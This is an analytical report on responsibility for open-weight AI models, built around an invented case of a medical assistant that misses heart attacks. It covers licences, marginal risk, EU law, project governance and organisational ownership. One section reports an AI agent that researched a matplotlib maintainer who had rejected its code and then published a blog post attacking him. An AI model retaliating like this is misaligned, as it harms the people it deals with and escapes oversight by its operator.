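A's model would not qualify for any class if its licence excluded medical use, because the weights must have a licence without such restrictions. White and colleagues decline to call BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, open for this reason. A developer that tries to prevent harmful uses can therefore count as less open than one that doesn't. But the framework is not meant to measure safety, and a complete release only makes it possible for other people to find faults, so C would still have had to search A's training data.

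### Does responsibility pass downstream with control?

Some people think responsibility should pass to whoever changes or runs the model, because they control it. If A had to answer for everything strangers built on its model, it might well stop publishing weights. Hospitals that want to keep patients' messages on their own computers would then lose a useful option, as would people who adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

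Others reply that the developer controls the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because a release is irreversible, what a developer does beforehand matters more. On this view, the developer is responsible for any risk that reasonable tests would have revealed, no matter who later runs the model.

In the invented case, A's responsibility depends largely on where the error came from. If A's original model already told people with obvious heart attacks to wait, a basic test of its medical advice would have shown this, and A should have corrected the model or warned people. If the original gave good advice and B's fine-tuning made it worse, the same test would have found no problem. A could have fine-tuned the model on some medical text to see how easily its advice got worse, but it can't reasonably do that for every field where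 someone might use the model.

The argument about release applies even more strongly to B, which also published weights it could not recall and knew its version was for medicine. This is awkward, because B's volunteers earned nothing and A had far more money for testing. But B's duty before release was fairly modest. It should have tested the model on common emergencies and reported the failures. That doesn't imply that B should pay the patient.

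Neither argument excuses C, which controlled the assistant and chose to release it. The fairest rule for A and B seems to be that each is responsible for what it could reasonably have found out before publishing, and that anyone who makes a later choice is responsible for that choice.

The rule is harder to apply when someone modifies a model to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, calls it unclear who should then be accountable, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open. The chest-pain case is different because nobody meant any harm. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang distinguish misuse from reckless use, which results from misguided or uninformed actions. C's conduct was reckless in this sense if it never tested the assistant on chest pain. The paper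 also mentions Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned for medicine, so B has real counterparts.

### The deepfake project

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 people involved in a project whose free software puts one person's face on another's body in a video. The project's leaders publicly opposed using it to make pornography without consent, but believed they could not prevent it. Their licence let anyone use the software for any purpose, a principle known as "Freedom 0". Many participants thought a filter would be pointless because users could remove it, and that people would turn to similar software if the project closed. One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting.

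Widder and colleagues point out that the project had chosen this licence. One leader who complained about having no control over users had helped choose it. By the time of the interviews, the choice was practically irreversible because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. This supports the argument about release, because the leaders had control when they chose the licence, even if they no longer thought of it as a choice.

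They also had more influence than they sometimes suggested. They refused technical help to people making pornography and banned them from the project's forums. One participant thought a built-in restriction would stop many people who lacked the skill to remove it. But one leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports and overlooked them because the reports helped improve the software.

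Eleven people from one project can't represent open source, and Widder and colleagues chose this project as an extreme case. Their distinction between harms of implementation and harms of use is still helpful. Public code lets other people find and fix faults in software, but does little to stop someone from using working software to hurt people.

The chest-pain error is mostly a fault in how the software works, so B can do more about it than the deepfake project could do about pornography. B can correct the model, and C has good reason to want the correction. B could also borrow the tactic of refusing support by helping only companies that share their test results.

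### Marginal risk

Several participants in the deepfake study said that somebody else would have made the same software anyway. A more careful version of this idea is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and other technology already make possible. If ten similar models are available, an eleventh may add very little risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a way to estimate the marginal risk of misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

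1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk would be without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to properly estimate the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That same year, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

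Models have become far more capable since then. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as other leading open models. This suggests that the release added little risk. But the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the existing risk may have been considerable.

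Developers can also repeat this argument with each release. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model carries 5% more risk than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that it added little, yet after ten releases the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog, and says that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate.

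Marginal risk can reasonably guide a developer's decision to publish a model, but it is a poor way to decide who should answer for an injury. If A had kept its weights private, B might have used another lab's model with the same fault, and the patient might have suffered the same harm. That possibility does not excuse A, just as in Chockler and Halpern's example Suzy broke the bottle even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

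It can also mislead people about how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where more capable models are usually more dangerous. For medical advice, weaker models may need more testing, because they are probably worse at recognising a heart attack.

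### Ways to keep some responsibility upstream

A developer can answer for its decision to publish a model most directly by testing the model before release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and other documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Other developers may have run such tests without describing them, but then the people who build on their models could not use the results.

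A developer that finds a danger can try to remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, taking harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker might overcome even a fairly resistant model in minutes, for tens of dollars. This evidence is about misuse, so it doesn't show whether a medical test by A would have prevented an accident like the patient's.

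In a staged release, the developer first lets selected testers use the model, or offers it only through its own servers, and publishes the weights later if nothing goes badly wrong. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends this. Casper and colleagues examined ten model families, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of staged release for any of them. But Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, according to Tse and colleagues. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights last. This shows that a commercial developer can delay publishing weights, but not that the delay prevented any harm. In the invented case, A would have learned from a few months of running the model on its own servers how many people asked about symptoms, but not what B would do to the model.

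A could also use its licence to forbid medical use. Some licences try to keep such limits in force when others modify the model. The licence for the BigCode project's models requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same or similar restrictions and to supply documentation at least as good as the original's (*The BigCode Project Governance Card*, 2023).

Licence restrictions tend to disappear when a model is built into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms by using a more permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) finds that AI licences designed to prohibit certain uses were kept in 4.2% of such cases. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New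 Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, report that these licences are becoming more common and call for better tools to check compliance.

Many supporters of open source object to the restrictions themselves. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation rejects even a ban on using software for torture. The foundation argues that nobody could enforce the ban and that complying with everyone's different ethical rules would be practically impossible. This position is more reasonable than the torture example makes it seem. If A banned medicine, B banned advertising and a third project banned military work, a company using all three models would need a lawyer to know what it could build. Still, if A had banned medical use and B had passed the ban on, C would at least have known that A did not consider its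 model ready for patients.

Documentation can include the same warning without forbidding anything. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, a page describing the model, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than others. The safety sections often contained only a warning that the model may produce harmful content, which would not have helped C. A sentence such as "missed 4 of 50 heart attacks in our tests" would have been much more useful, and B could have written it in a minute after running the tests.

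Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face have some power that developers lack. They can set conditions for downloading a model, as they did for BigCode's StarCoder, whose users had to accept the licence and share their contact details (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023). They can also remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but determined people can find or keep another copy. Platforms also struggle to identify models that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues.

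The deepfake study contains some evidence that pressure from platforms can change a project's behaviour. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. The project's leaders then published their statements against unethical use and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login. They complained that a rival project that linked to a pornographic website had not faced the same treatment.

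In the chest-pain case, a gate would probably have been more useful than a prohibition. A's list of downloaders would have included B, and B's would have included C, so a warning about a fault could have reached the hospital in two or three messages.

### What EU law leaves with each party

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from two main duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or give information about the model to companies that build on it. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and its licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model. The Act does not require providers to publish the training data, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

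A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model or makes money from it in certain other ways, such as collecting users' personal data in return for access. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify either. A licence with a narrow restriction for safety reasons is more likely to qualify.

The exemption also ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure. In the invented case, training A's model took 6×10²⁴ operations, which is below that threshold.

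If A qualifies, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but neither helps a patient much. The exemption removes A's duty to explain the model's abilities and limitations, which would have been the most useful one to C. C may still get this information through the written agreement that Article 25 requires, but A and B could refuse to sign one.

B probably has no duties under the Act, because its fine-tuning used far less than a third of the original compute. C has the most. The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, so C could not avoid its duties by publishing the assistant's code.

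B's protection under the Product Liability Directive lasts only while its work is non-commercial. Work doesn't become commercial just because the software is in a public repository, but it can if the software is supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If B required contact details for access to its model, it should therefore use them for warnings and corrections, and never for marketing.

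C still answers to the patient for defects in B's free model, which seems fair because C could test the model and earned money from the result. Whether the Directive covers A depends on why A published its model. A university laboratory that released a model for research would probably be outside the Directive. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services looks much more commercial. Courts have yet to decide how closely a release must be connected to paid services to count as commercial.

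| Party | Under the AI Act | Under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A | A copyright policy and a summary of training data, if it qualifies for the exemption | Liable for defects in its own model if the release was commercial |
| B | Probably no duties | Not liable while its work is non-commercial |
| C | All the duties of a high-risk provider, once those rules apply | Liable for the whole assistant, including faults from A and B |

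The patient can therefore sue C, and perhaps A. If C is bankrupt and A's release was not commercial, the patient's main remaining option is to sue D for negligence.

None of this requires anyone to correct B's model. C can repair its own copy but has no duty to tell the other companies that use the same weights. The Cyber Resilience Act gives some organisations that support open-source software a role as stewards, but the law covers security, not medical advice. Unless someone in project B has agreed to maintain the model, the faulty version may stay online, where other companies can download it.

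## How open-source projects decide who is answerable

Project B could correct its medical model only if somebody in the project has the authority to publish a new version. Each open-source project decides for itself who has that authority, and an outsider can learn a lot about who is answerable by asking who may merge a change (accept it into the official version), release a version, refuse a contribution, and remove code or people.

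### Four ways to hold authority

Each project in this table is a well-known example of one arrangement.

| | Single lead: Linux kernel | Elected committee: Python | Foundation: PyTorch | Company: Redis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges changes | Linus Torvalds, mostly on requests from the maintainers of each part | Core developers | Maintainers of each module | Maintainers whom the company appoints |
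| Releases versions | Torvalds | A release manager for each version | A release team | The company |
| Has the last word on refusals | Torvalds | A steering council of five | Core maintainers | The company |
| Removes people | A conduct committee, with an advisory board's approval | Four of the five council members | Core maintainers | The company |
| Answers to outsiders | The maintainer of each part, and a security team | The Python Software Foundation on legal matters, and a security team | The PyTorch Foundation on legal matters, and maintainers on faults | The company |

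A single lead can settle an argument quickly. In 2025 Linus Torvalds removed the bcachefs file system from the Linux kernel after long disputes with its developer about the rules for submitting changes. But a project with a single lead depends heavily on that person's judgement and health. Python, a programming language, had a single lead until Guido van Rossum stepped down in 2018. Its core developers now elect a steering council, which they can vote out, and no more than two council members may work for the same employer.

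PyTorch is software that many developers use to build and train AI models. Meta created it and in 2022 handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation. Companies sit on the foundation's board, but they have no reserved places among the maintainers who make technical decisions. This protects the software from its sponsors, but it also means that an outsider with a legal complaint will reach an organisation that doesn't decide what goes into the code.

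One company controls Redis, a database. In March 2024 the company put new versions under more restrictive licences, and outsiders could do little except leave. Several developers did, and with the Linux Foundation's support they continued from the last open version under the name Valkey. Such a copy, called a fork, is the traditional check on anyone who controls an open-source project. It is a weaker check on the developer of an AI model. Anyone can copy the weights, but continuing the work may take training data and computing power that only the developer has.

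BigScience, the year-long collaboration of about a thousand people that produced the BLOOM model, fits none of the four columns. Its participants divided the work among groups for areas such as law, evaluation and documentation. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) describes how they chose the model's tests. Anyone in the project could propose one, and the participants then met to put the proposals into a common format. They also wrote a model card, which they meant to keep updating, and a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, which they saw as a way for the community to keep some control.

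The same article announces that the collaboration is winding down and encourages others to continue the work. The licence and model card would outlast the collaboration, but a licence does little unless somebody is prepared to enforce it, and a model card that is supposed to change needs an editor. BigScience had divided up the work of making a model more thoughtfully than most projects do, but a hospital that found a fault in BLOOM two years later would still have needed to know which of the thousand people involved to contact.

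### The steward in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that connect to a device or network. It defines an open-source software steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give sustained, systematic support to particular open-source products intended for commercial activities, and who ensures those products remain viable. The support may consist of hosting the code, running the platform where developers collaborate, or steering development.

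The Act defines a manufacturer much as the Product Liability Directive does. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how to tell the roles apart. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, anyone who charges for the software itself is a manufacturer. A company that offers both a paid and a free version has a manufacturer's duties for the paid version and a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version. Asking for donations doesn't make a project commercial, even if the donations exceed its costs, unless they are really a price for access.

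A contributor is someone who supplies code to a project they are not responsible for. The Commission interprets responsibility for a project as belonging to whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Permission to write to the code repository is not enough. This version of the control criterion is sensible because dozens of people may be able to change a file while only two or three decide what the public receives.

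| Role | Test | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Supplies code without controlling releases | None | None |
| Steward | A legal person that gives sustained support but doesn't market the product | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | None |
| Manufacturer | Markets the product under its own name | Meeting security requirements, handling vulnerabilities for a support period that is usually at least five years, and reporting | Yes |

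The steward's security policy must help developers build a secure product and deal with vulnerabilities, and the steward must show the policy to the authorities if they give reasons for asking. If the steward takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It must report severe security incidents that affect systems it provides to the developers.

A steward that does none of this pays no fine, and under the Act EU countries should not impose other financial penalties. In Bovens's terms, the steward is an actor that must explain itself to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, but the consequences are slight. That may be right for a foundation with three employees, but it seems generous to a large company that acts as steward for the free version of a product it also sells.

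The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Stewards' reporting duties come from a separate article, so a foundation should check which of the two dates applies to it.

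Foundations have mostly welcomed the new role. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* names seven that are working together, including the Apache, Eclipse, Python and Rust foundations, and quotes Eclipse's director, Mike Milinkovich, as generally pleased with the result. But Rybczynska (2025) points out in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that nobody had formally defined this kind of steward before. The limits of the role are still in dispute.

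One dispute is over how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), which lobbies on security policy, wanted the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, and complains that the final guidance omits this exemption. A company that lends a project some server space might therefore worry about taking on a steward's duties. Under the definition, a steward must aim to provide sustained support and help keep the product viable. This should exclude most casual helpers, but the company can't be certain that it is excluded.

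Another question is how much a steward owes beyond the legal minimum. In a discussion published by the Eclipse Foundation, one participant thinks stewards should have a process for announcing the end of a project, since "otherwise they wouldn't be much of a steward". Another replies that the law requires less than that. Both are right, because the first is using "steward" in its ordinary sense and the second is using the Act's definition.

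### Would the role suit an AI model?

The Act would not help the patient in the invented case. It excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, as C's assistant may well be. It also generally excludes software that runs on someone else's computer and that people only use through a web browser, as D's patients do. Whether the Act covers B's model is less clear. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights consists of numbers, so a court might apply the Act to the program that runs the model and not to the model itself. Orrick reports that the Commission may address the overlap between this law and the AI Act in later guidance.

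Even if the Act did apply, it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and nobody attacked the assistant. A steward could have an excellent security policy for B's model without ever testing whether the model recognises a heart attack.

The Act's method is still worth copying. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component has to correct it and tell whoever maintains the component, and should share the correction where applicable. A similar duty for harmful medical advice would require C to tell B about the chest-pain error, and other companies that use B's model could then learn of it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the July guidance, the manufacturer need not report a flaw if the component's maintainer already knows about it or the component no longer has a maintainer. The method therefore works only while someone at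 B reads the reports.

Some details would have to change for a medical model. Developers often keep a security flaw secret until they have fixed it, so that attackers can't use it. There is seldom a reason to keep quiet about a model that misses heart attacks, and each day of silence puts more patients at risk. A programmer can usually fix a security flaw and confirm the fix, but a model that B has retrained to recognise one description of a heart attack may become worse at recognising another. The model's steward would need to run the same full set of test cases after every correction.

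The steward would also need to be a legal entity, which B may not be. A patients' charity, a university or an association of hospitals could take the role on B's behalf. To do the job, it would need the volunteers to let it see fault reports and withdraw a version.

### Contributions written with AI

A project also has to decide who answers for AI-written work that a person submits. Three large software projects have decided this differently. LLVM is a set of tools for turning source code into programs, and QEMU is software that imitates one computer on another.

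| Project | Policy | Disclosure | Sign-off | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Accepts AI-assisted work | A line naming the tool and model | Only a person may sign | The person who submits the work must review all of it |
| LLVM | Accepts it if a person is involved throughout | A label on work with substantial AI content | No sign-off line, but the contributor counts as the author | Contributors must read the work before asking anyone else to |
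| QEMU (policy of June 2025) | Declined it | Not applicable | Contributors could not safely sign for it | Not applicable |

A sign-off is a line in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their work under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify this. Whoever signs takes full responsibility for the contribution, no matter which tool produced it.

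QEMU uses the same certificate but came to the opposite conclusion, because its developers thought the copyright status of AI output was too uncertain for anyone to certify honestly. This worry is reasonable, and better AI models would not remove it, since it is about ownership rather than whether the code works. The kernel's rule leaves the copyright risk with the person who signs, who probably can't trace where a model learned something any better than QEMU's maintainers can.

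LLVM is more concerned about its reviewers' time, because a contributor can now produce in a minute what an expert needs an hour to check. It therefore expects contributors to understand their work well enough to answer questions about it, and it bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. It also keeps AI away from the easy tasks it sets aside for newcomers. A careful project would ask for both a signature, which shows who is responsible for a change, and answers to reviewers' questions, which may reveal whether that person has understood it.

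For B, the difficult contributions are more likely to be training text than code. Someone could generate ten thousand conversations between patients and doctors overnight and sign for all of them after reading only twenty. If one conversation in a hundred gives dangerous advice, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). Checking three hundred raises the chance to about 95%. B should state how large a sample it expects a contributor to check, and a different person should check a second sample.

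### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up some of the code in matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused the maintainer of prejudice and of protecting a personal position. It later posted an apology.

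Shambaugh had every right to refuse. It was harder to decide who should answer for the post, because nobody at matplotlib knew who was running the agent. About a week later, the operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator said they had supervised it very little and had not told it to attack anyone.

Hardly anyone proposed to hold the agent responsible. The operator had chosen its instructions, given it accounts and let it publish without review, which is enough for blame on Königs's account of careless engineers. The operator did eventually explain, but as an anonymous person could have stopped answering at any time, and matplotlib could do no more than ban an account. So although it was fairly clear who was responsible, accountability was mostly missing. Blycha and colleagues' proposal to tie every agent to an identified legal person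 would have helped much more than any advance in explaining how models work.

The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article, and its editor apologised publicly. AI had again produced something false or unfair about Shambaugh, but this time the publisher was a named organisation with an editor and a reputation to lose.

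An open-source project can't stop strangers from running agents, but it can refuse work from any account that has no identifiable person behind it. This would exclude some honest contributors who prefer to stay anonymous, which is a real drawback because open-source projects have long judged people by their code rather than their names. As a compromise, a project could let contributors use a pseudonym in public if one maintainer knows how to reach them.

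### What unpaid maintainers can owe

Many maintainers would object to all of this. They work in their spare time and give the result away, and almost every open-source licence excludes any warranty. They would argue that if they had to behave like a medical company, they would stop, leaving users with less free software and no better protection. The reply is that users depend on the work anyway, and bad advice injures a patient just as much when the model is free.

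Some evidence from 2024 suggests that volunteers document little about their models when nobody asks them to. In *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) found 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face that June. Developers had documented some evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks or limitations for 2.2%. More than 86% came from accounts with a single member, so most open models had one uploader and no committee or foundation.

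In a smaller group of about 7,000 well-documented models, those with a reported evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of having a section on risks. Larger teams documented risks more often. Medical models were no more likely than the rest to have their risks documented, which is the most worrying result for a hospital. Among 789 language models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones were less likely to come with any account of their risks.

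These figures describe the platform at one point in time, and it has changed since. Chae and colleagues later found that almost all of the 500 most downloaded models have a model card, which is more encouraging, though the most popular models aren't typical. The link between evaluation and risk documentation doesn't prove that one leads to the other, since careful people may do both. But the earlier study makes it doubtful that good habits will spread without any rule or reward, because the competition that developers cared about rewarded only accuracy.

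Specialists in open AI also disagree about what obligations its developers have. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for which 75 people registered, more than half of them academics. In small groups, participants imagined the world they wanted in ten years, then listed actions that might lead to it. They agreed fairly easily on a vision in which people treat AI systems as a shared resource and look after them together.

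The proposed actions were harder to reconcile. One was a "safe harbor for open developers", which would legally protect people who release models. Another was a liability regime that would hold developers accountable for foreseeable harms. One group listed both making openness compulsory and keeping models closed where necessary to protect marginalised communities. Other participants warned against holding open models to higher ethical standards than closed ones. Participants also disagreed about whether releasing more models is enough, or whether people need training and support before they can use them.

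Smith and colleagues treat the disagreements as a finding and did not look for a consensus. The workshop shows that people who share an ideal of stewardship can want opposite rules for the steward. We can't infer from it how common each view is, because most participants were based in the United States.

A law could combine the safe harbour with the liability regime by protecting volunteers who ran a basic test, published the results and passed on warnings, but not anyone who hid a failure they knew about. This resembles the RISE Act's bargain for professional tools, but adds a duty to test to the duty to disclose. B would have to do perhaps a few days' work per release. C would keep the expensive duties, such as testing the finished assistant and compensating patients, because it has customers to pay for them.

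C could also pay for some of B's work. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, at least, financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make a project commercial, although volunteers sometimes fear that accepting a company's money will legally make them a business. If a company regularly supports the project and builds the software into a product it sells, however, the software does count as intended for commercial activities, so an organisation that keeps the project going may become a steward. That seems a fair exchange, because the project gets a reliable income and somebody accepts a few light duties in return.

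The objection is a good reason not to demand open-ended support from B, but B took on some duties when it chose to call its model medical. A project that doesn't want those duties can describe its model as an untested experiment, as long as the description is sincere.

### A governance clause for project B

B's volunteers could settle most of these questions on a single page. The clause below is invented, like the rest of the case, and is written for a small group that isn't a legal entity. It makes withdrawing a version easier than publishing one, because a mistaken release could injure someone, while a mistaken withdrawal would only inconvenience users. The release leads answer to the review panel.

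1. Two release leads, whose names appear on the model's page, must both agree before the project publishes a version. Either of them may withdraw a version alone.
2. Any reviewer may accept code or training text, but nobody may accept their own. Either release lead may refuse a contribution and must give a reason.
3. Before each release, the release leads test the model on the project's full set of medical emergencies and publish every failure. If the new version misses more emergencies than the last one, they don't release it.
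4. Contributors may use AI if they name the tool, have checked the work themselves and can answer questions about it. For large batches of text, the contributor and a reviewer each read a separate random sample of at least 300 items. A release lead must know how to reach the person behind every account.
5. Anyone may report harmful advice to the address on the model's page. A release lead replies within three days. On confirming a dangerous fault, the release lead puts a warning on the page the same day and writes to everyone who has registered to receive warnings.
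6. A panel of two clinicians and one representative of the model's users may question the release leads about any decision. It may replace a release lead by majority vote.
7. The project answers for its tests, its warnings and the versions it publishes. It asks companies to test their own products and to report faults back, and it does not promise to compensate anyone for harm that those products cause.
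8. A release lead who wants to leave gives 60 days' notice. If nobody takes over, the remaining lead states on the model's page that the project no longer maintains it.

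## Making an assignment of responsibility work inside an organisation

A clause like project B's works only if the people it names can do what it requires. Suppose company C makes one of its product managers the owner of the medical assistant. A week before launch, she sees it tell a test patient with chest pain to wait until morning. Only the sales director, who has promised hospital D a launch date, can change that date. The product manager is formally the owner, but she can only report the problem and has no authority to delay the launch.

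### What an owner needs

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) presents the Hourglass Model, a framework that shows how an organisation's management turns laws, ethical principles and public pressure into everyday tasks for the people who build and run its AI systems. The researchers developed it with companies that use AI and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. An appendix lists 67 tasks and assigns many of them to an "AI system owner".

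Each AI system has one such owner, who oversees decisions about its development, deployment, operation and retirement. Before a version goes into use, the owner reviews all the documents about it and checks that it meets performance targets the organisation set beforehand. Afterwards, the owner makes sure somebody monitors the system, with thresholds that trigger an alarm. The owner needs authority, resources and knowledge of the system to do this.

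C's product manager needs to know what the assistant is for, whose model it runs on and which tests it has failed, but she doesn't need to understand the weights. The Hourglass Model also gives each algorithm its own owner where possible, even if the algorithm came from outside the organisation. At C, an engineer would therefore be accountable for B's model and would check B's page for warnings. This rule is useful for free models because nobody from project B will contact C with those warnings.

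The person responsible for the AI assistant needs the authority to delay its launch and to switch it off without first persuading the sales director. They also need resources, mostly other people's time to write the test cases, run them and read the answers.

She also needs records. The Hourglass Model calls for a register of every AI system an organisation is developing, is using or has retired, with an identifier and the relevant documents for each. After an injury, the register should show which version of the assistant answered the patient. Without it, C could spend the first week of an investigation finding that out.

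Finally, an owner needs someone to answer to, and the Hourglass Model is weaker here. A "Head of AI" oversees all the organisation's AI work, but the system owner's job description doesn't cover who may question the owner's decisions or replace the owner. The owner also approves the system after overseeing its development.

Owners apply their employer's standard. Their tasks repeatedly involve checking whether a system fits "the organization's values and risk tolerance", and Mäntymäki and colleagues call the framework value-agnostic. The framework does include separate reviews of legal compliance and of health and safety. But if C's managers would accept a few missed heart attacks in return for shorter queues, a conscientious owner could approve the assistant and still be following the framework. A steward looks after something for the sake of others, so somebody in the process has to be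 able to reject C's idea of a tolerable risk.

Mäntymäki and colleagues also treat ownership mainly as work for the design stage, and don't expect organisations to monitor it continuously as they would data or performance. That seems a mistake, because an owner who had two testers and direct access to the chief executive in January may have neither by June, even though the register still lists the same person.

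### Separating the owner from the checker

Banks assigned owners to their mathematical models long before most companies did so for AI, partly because a bad model of loan losses can ruin a bank. In guidance from 2011, American bank supervisors said a model's owner should be accountable for its use and performance, and someone else should examine it critically. They called this examination "effective challenge" and said it depended on the challengers' competence, incentives and influence. Since 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has also expected banks to put a senior manager in charge of the whole arrangement if they use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

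Influence is easy to overlook. A junior analyst can be right about a model and still lose every argument with the head of lending.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, proposes something similar for AI in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The owner of a deployment would first have to show what the system is for, how the tests went and what risk remains. People who neither built nor run the system would then challenge the test plan, the thresholds and the conditions for using it. Finally, internal auditors would assess whether the controls are well designed and, where relevant, whether they work. The proposal, which is not binding, also recommends outside assurance in some cases. The company has an interest in that recommendation because it insures AI.

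Under this arrangement, C's product manager would have to persuade a colleague who had not worked on the assistant and whose bonus didn't depend on the launch. The colleague might know less about the assistant than she does, but would have no reason to hope that the chest-pain result was a fluke. Each of them might be less careful because the other is also checking. C can reduce that risk by having the colleague run a few tests before seeing her results.

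### The four responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has written this separation of duties into its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who manages these risks, give those people suitable resources and encourage a healthy attitude to risk.

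Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners, checking on them, and conducting risk assessments. Assurance means advising the board, or another independent body, on whether all of this is adequate.

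More than a year after the Code appeared, companies could still reasonably be unsure what Commitment 8 required of them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, addresses how to interpret the commitment and what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It considers each measure's wording, purpose and related law, compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

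The Code also contains a short checklist of its own. It presumes that a company has fulfilled Measure 8.1 if the company has, as appropriate for its risks, done the following:

1. It has given oversight to a particular committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another independent body.
2. It has given ownership to executives who also run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, and they have passed narrower duties to the managers below them.
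3. It has given support and monitoring to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not responsible for research or products.
4. It has given assurance to somebody like a head of internal audit, with a team and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

The Code lets smaller companies give most of the oversight to one board member and have the board review the process from time to time instead of appointing an auditor. They still need an executive for support and monitoring, but the Code doesn't repeat its rule that this person must stay out of research and products.

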